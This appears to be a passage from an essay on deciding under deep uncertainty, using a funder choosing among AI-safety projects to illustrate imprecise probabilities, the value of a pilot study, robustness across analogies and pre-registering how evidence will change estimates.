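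One response is that people in this situation should have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose the standard would change the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points in one direction or the other, and the evidence allows any probability from 35% to 75% that the change is for the better. The expected effect then ranges from a 0.15-point increase in risk to a 0.25-point reduction, so the grant is worth making under some probabilities in the set but not under others.

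Greaves compares three rules for acting on such a set:

- An option is permissible unless an alternative is better on every probability in the set. The funder may then either make the grant or refuse it.
- An option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set. The funder then does wrong either way.
- Whatever all the probabilities agree on is settled and the rest is indeterminate. There is then no fact about whether the grant is permissible.

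She thinks the rule that leaves the matter indeterminate best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, though she isn't sure the discomfort is justified. People face choices with the same structure when they pick a degree course or decide whether to have children, and most manage to choose.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, draws a more troubling conclusion from the most permissive of these rules, which he calls maximality. He argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer a charity that provides malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children, because the long-term effects of both are so uncertain. He expects a similar problem for work on the far future, including work on the dangers of AI, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims and little prospect of getting any.

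Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, and he describes its faults. Suppose someone offers two bets in quick succession. One wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but maximality can permit a person to decline first one and then the other. A stricter rule, which ranks each option by its lowest expected value, avoids this if people plan ahead. But it requires extreme pessimism and can require people to pay to avoid free information.

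*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she thinks. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, doubts that sets of probabilities convey well what it is like to have no idea what to do. Greaves acknowledges the orthodox reply, that people should settle on one probability and act on the expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends a version of this reply, treating the problem as one of fragile probabilities, which further evidence could easily change.

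The funder's eight cases illustrate fragility. The means of 0.60 and 0.56 are close, but one failure in AI would leave the first above 0.5 and push the second well below it. Lewis's account seems more useful to a funder than a set of probabilities, because it shows which estimates are worth improving. It is less convincing where no evidence is likely to arrive, as with the effects of a grant a thousand years from now, because a precise 0.56 would then reflect little more than a preference for having a number.

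### Acting on a rough probability

Some decisions can't wait until these disputes are settled. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the Challenger disaster, observes that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested. For urgent decisions, doing nothing is also a choice, and people have to make it with the same rough figures.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. This is sensible when they can learn something by waiting, or when they have not yet shrunk their estimate to account for the uncertainty. But if a funder has already made every justified adjustment and can learn nothing more, a fragile estimate of 0.56 supports the same grant as a firm one, because reducing it again would count the same uncertainty twice.

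Funders can often learn something before they commit all their money. Suppose the full reporting standard costs $1 million and would be worth $2 million to the funder if it helps and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability that it helps is 0.48, the expected benefit is $960,000, which is less than the cost, so the funder should refuse. But for $100,000 it could first run a pilot with a few companies to see whether small failures reveal causes that larger ones might share. Suppose the pilot would reveal such causes 80% of the time if the standard is going to help, and 30% of the time if it isn't.

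The pilot has a 54% chance of finding them. If it does, the probability that the standard helps rises to 71%, and the funder pays for the standard. Otherwise the probability falls to 21%, and the funder stops. The plan has an expected gain of $128,000 after the cost of the pilot, compared with an expected loss of $40,000 from making the full grant at once.

With these figures, the pilot is the best choice for any starting probability between 36% and 67%. That range includes 60% from the full count, 56% from the weighted count, 48% from the method of Ord and colleagues, and even 45% from the calculation that deducts twice, so the funder doesn't have to decide which estimate is right.

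The result depends on the pilot being informative. If the pilot were equally likely to find shared causes whether or not the standard helps, the funder would lose $100,000. A pilot can also finish too late to influence a law that a government is already writing.

**Options that do well under several analogies.** The funder can also compare projects without deciding which field AI most resembles. Suppose a third team proposes that outside evaluators run the AI test and publish any failures they find. The funder scores each project from 0 to 10 for its usefulness under three analogies:

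| Project | AI is like aviation | AI is like the early internet | AI is like nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| AI test | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Outside evaluators | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Whichever analogy is right, the outside evaluators are not the best choice, but they are at most 3 points behind it. The reporting standard can be 9 points behind, and the test 6. If aviation and the early internet are equally likely to be the right comparison, the evaluators have the highest expected score when the probability that the nuclear comparison is right is between 20% and 57%. A funder who is confident that this probability is outside that range should choose one of the other projects.

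An option may look safe only because the funder picked analogies that are similar to each other. For example, adding columns for railways and chemical plants would make the reporting standard look good in four columns out of five but would add little evidence. An analogy under which a project does harm is also worth including, because a funder whose table has no negative numbers is assuming away the problem that Greaves raises.

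Both methods depend on the funder responding honestly to new evidence. Bad results are easy to explain away, so it helps to write down beforehand what would change the estimate. When the surgical checklist failed in Ontario, its supporters blamed the hospitals. They may have been right, but they had not said in advance what result would count against the checklist.

Drug companies face similar temptations when they borrow data from old trials. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies should specify their priors in advance, look for all relevant earlier studies, including unfavourable ones, and state how many patients the borrowed evidence is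 equivalent to. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that they should justify their designs with explicit criteria for success.

The funder could do the same on a single page. The funder would list the eight past efforts, including the three that did not clearly help, and show how they lead to a starting estimate of 0.48, given 60% confidence in the comparison and a 0.30 chance of helping if the comparison is unsound. The funder would also define what the pilot must find to count as a success, state that success will raise the estimate to 71% and failure will lower it to 21%, and commit to paying for the full standard only if the estimate is above 50%. Someone with no stake in the project should check the 80% and 30% used to calculate the 71% and 21%, since a supporter could set the 30% too low and make a successful pilot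 seem more convincing than it is. Ord and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which one team makes the assessment and another tries to prove it wrong.

The pilot may still produce a result nobody thought of, such as companies reporting thousands of trivial faults and concealing the serious ones. The funder would then have to revise the estimate by judgement, but could see from the page how far the figure had moved and which assumption had failed. The funder should be especially suspicious of a revised figure above 90%, because Open Philanthropy's staff were often wrong when they felt that sure.
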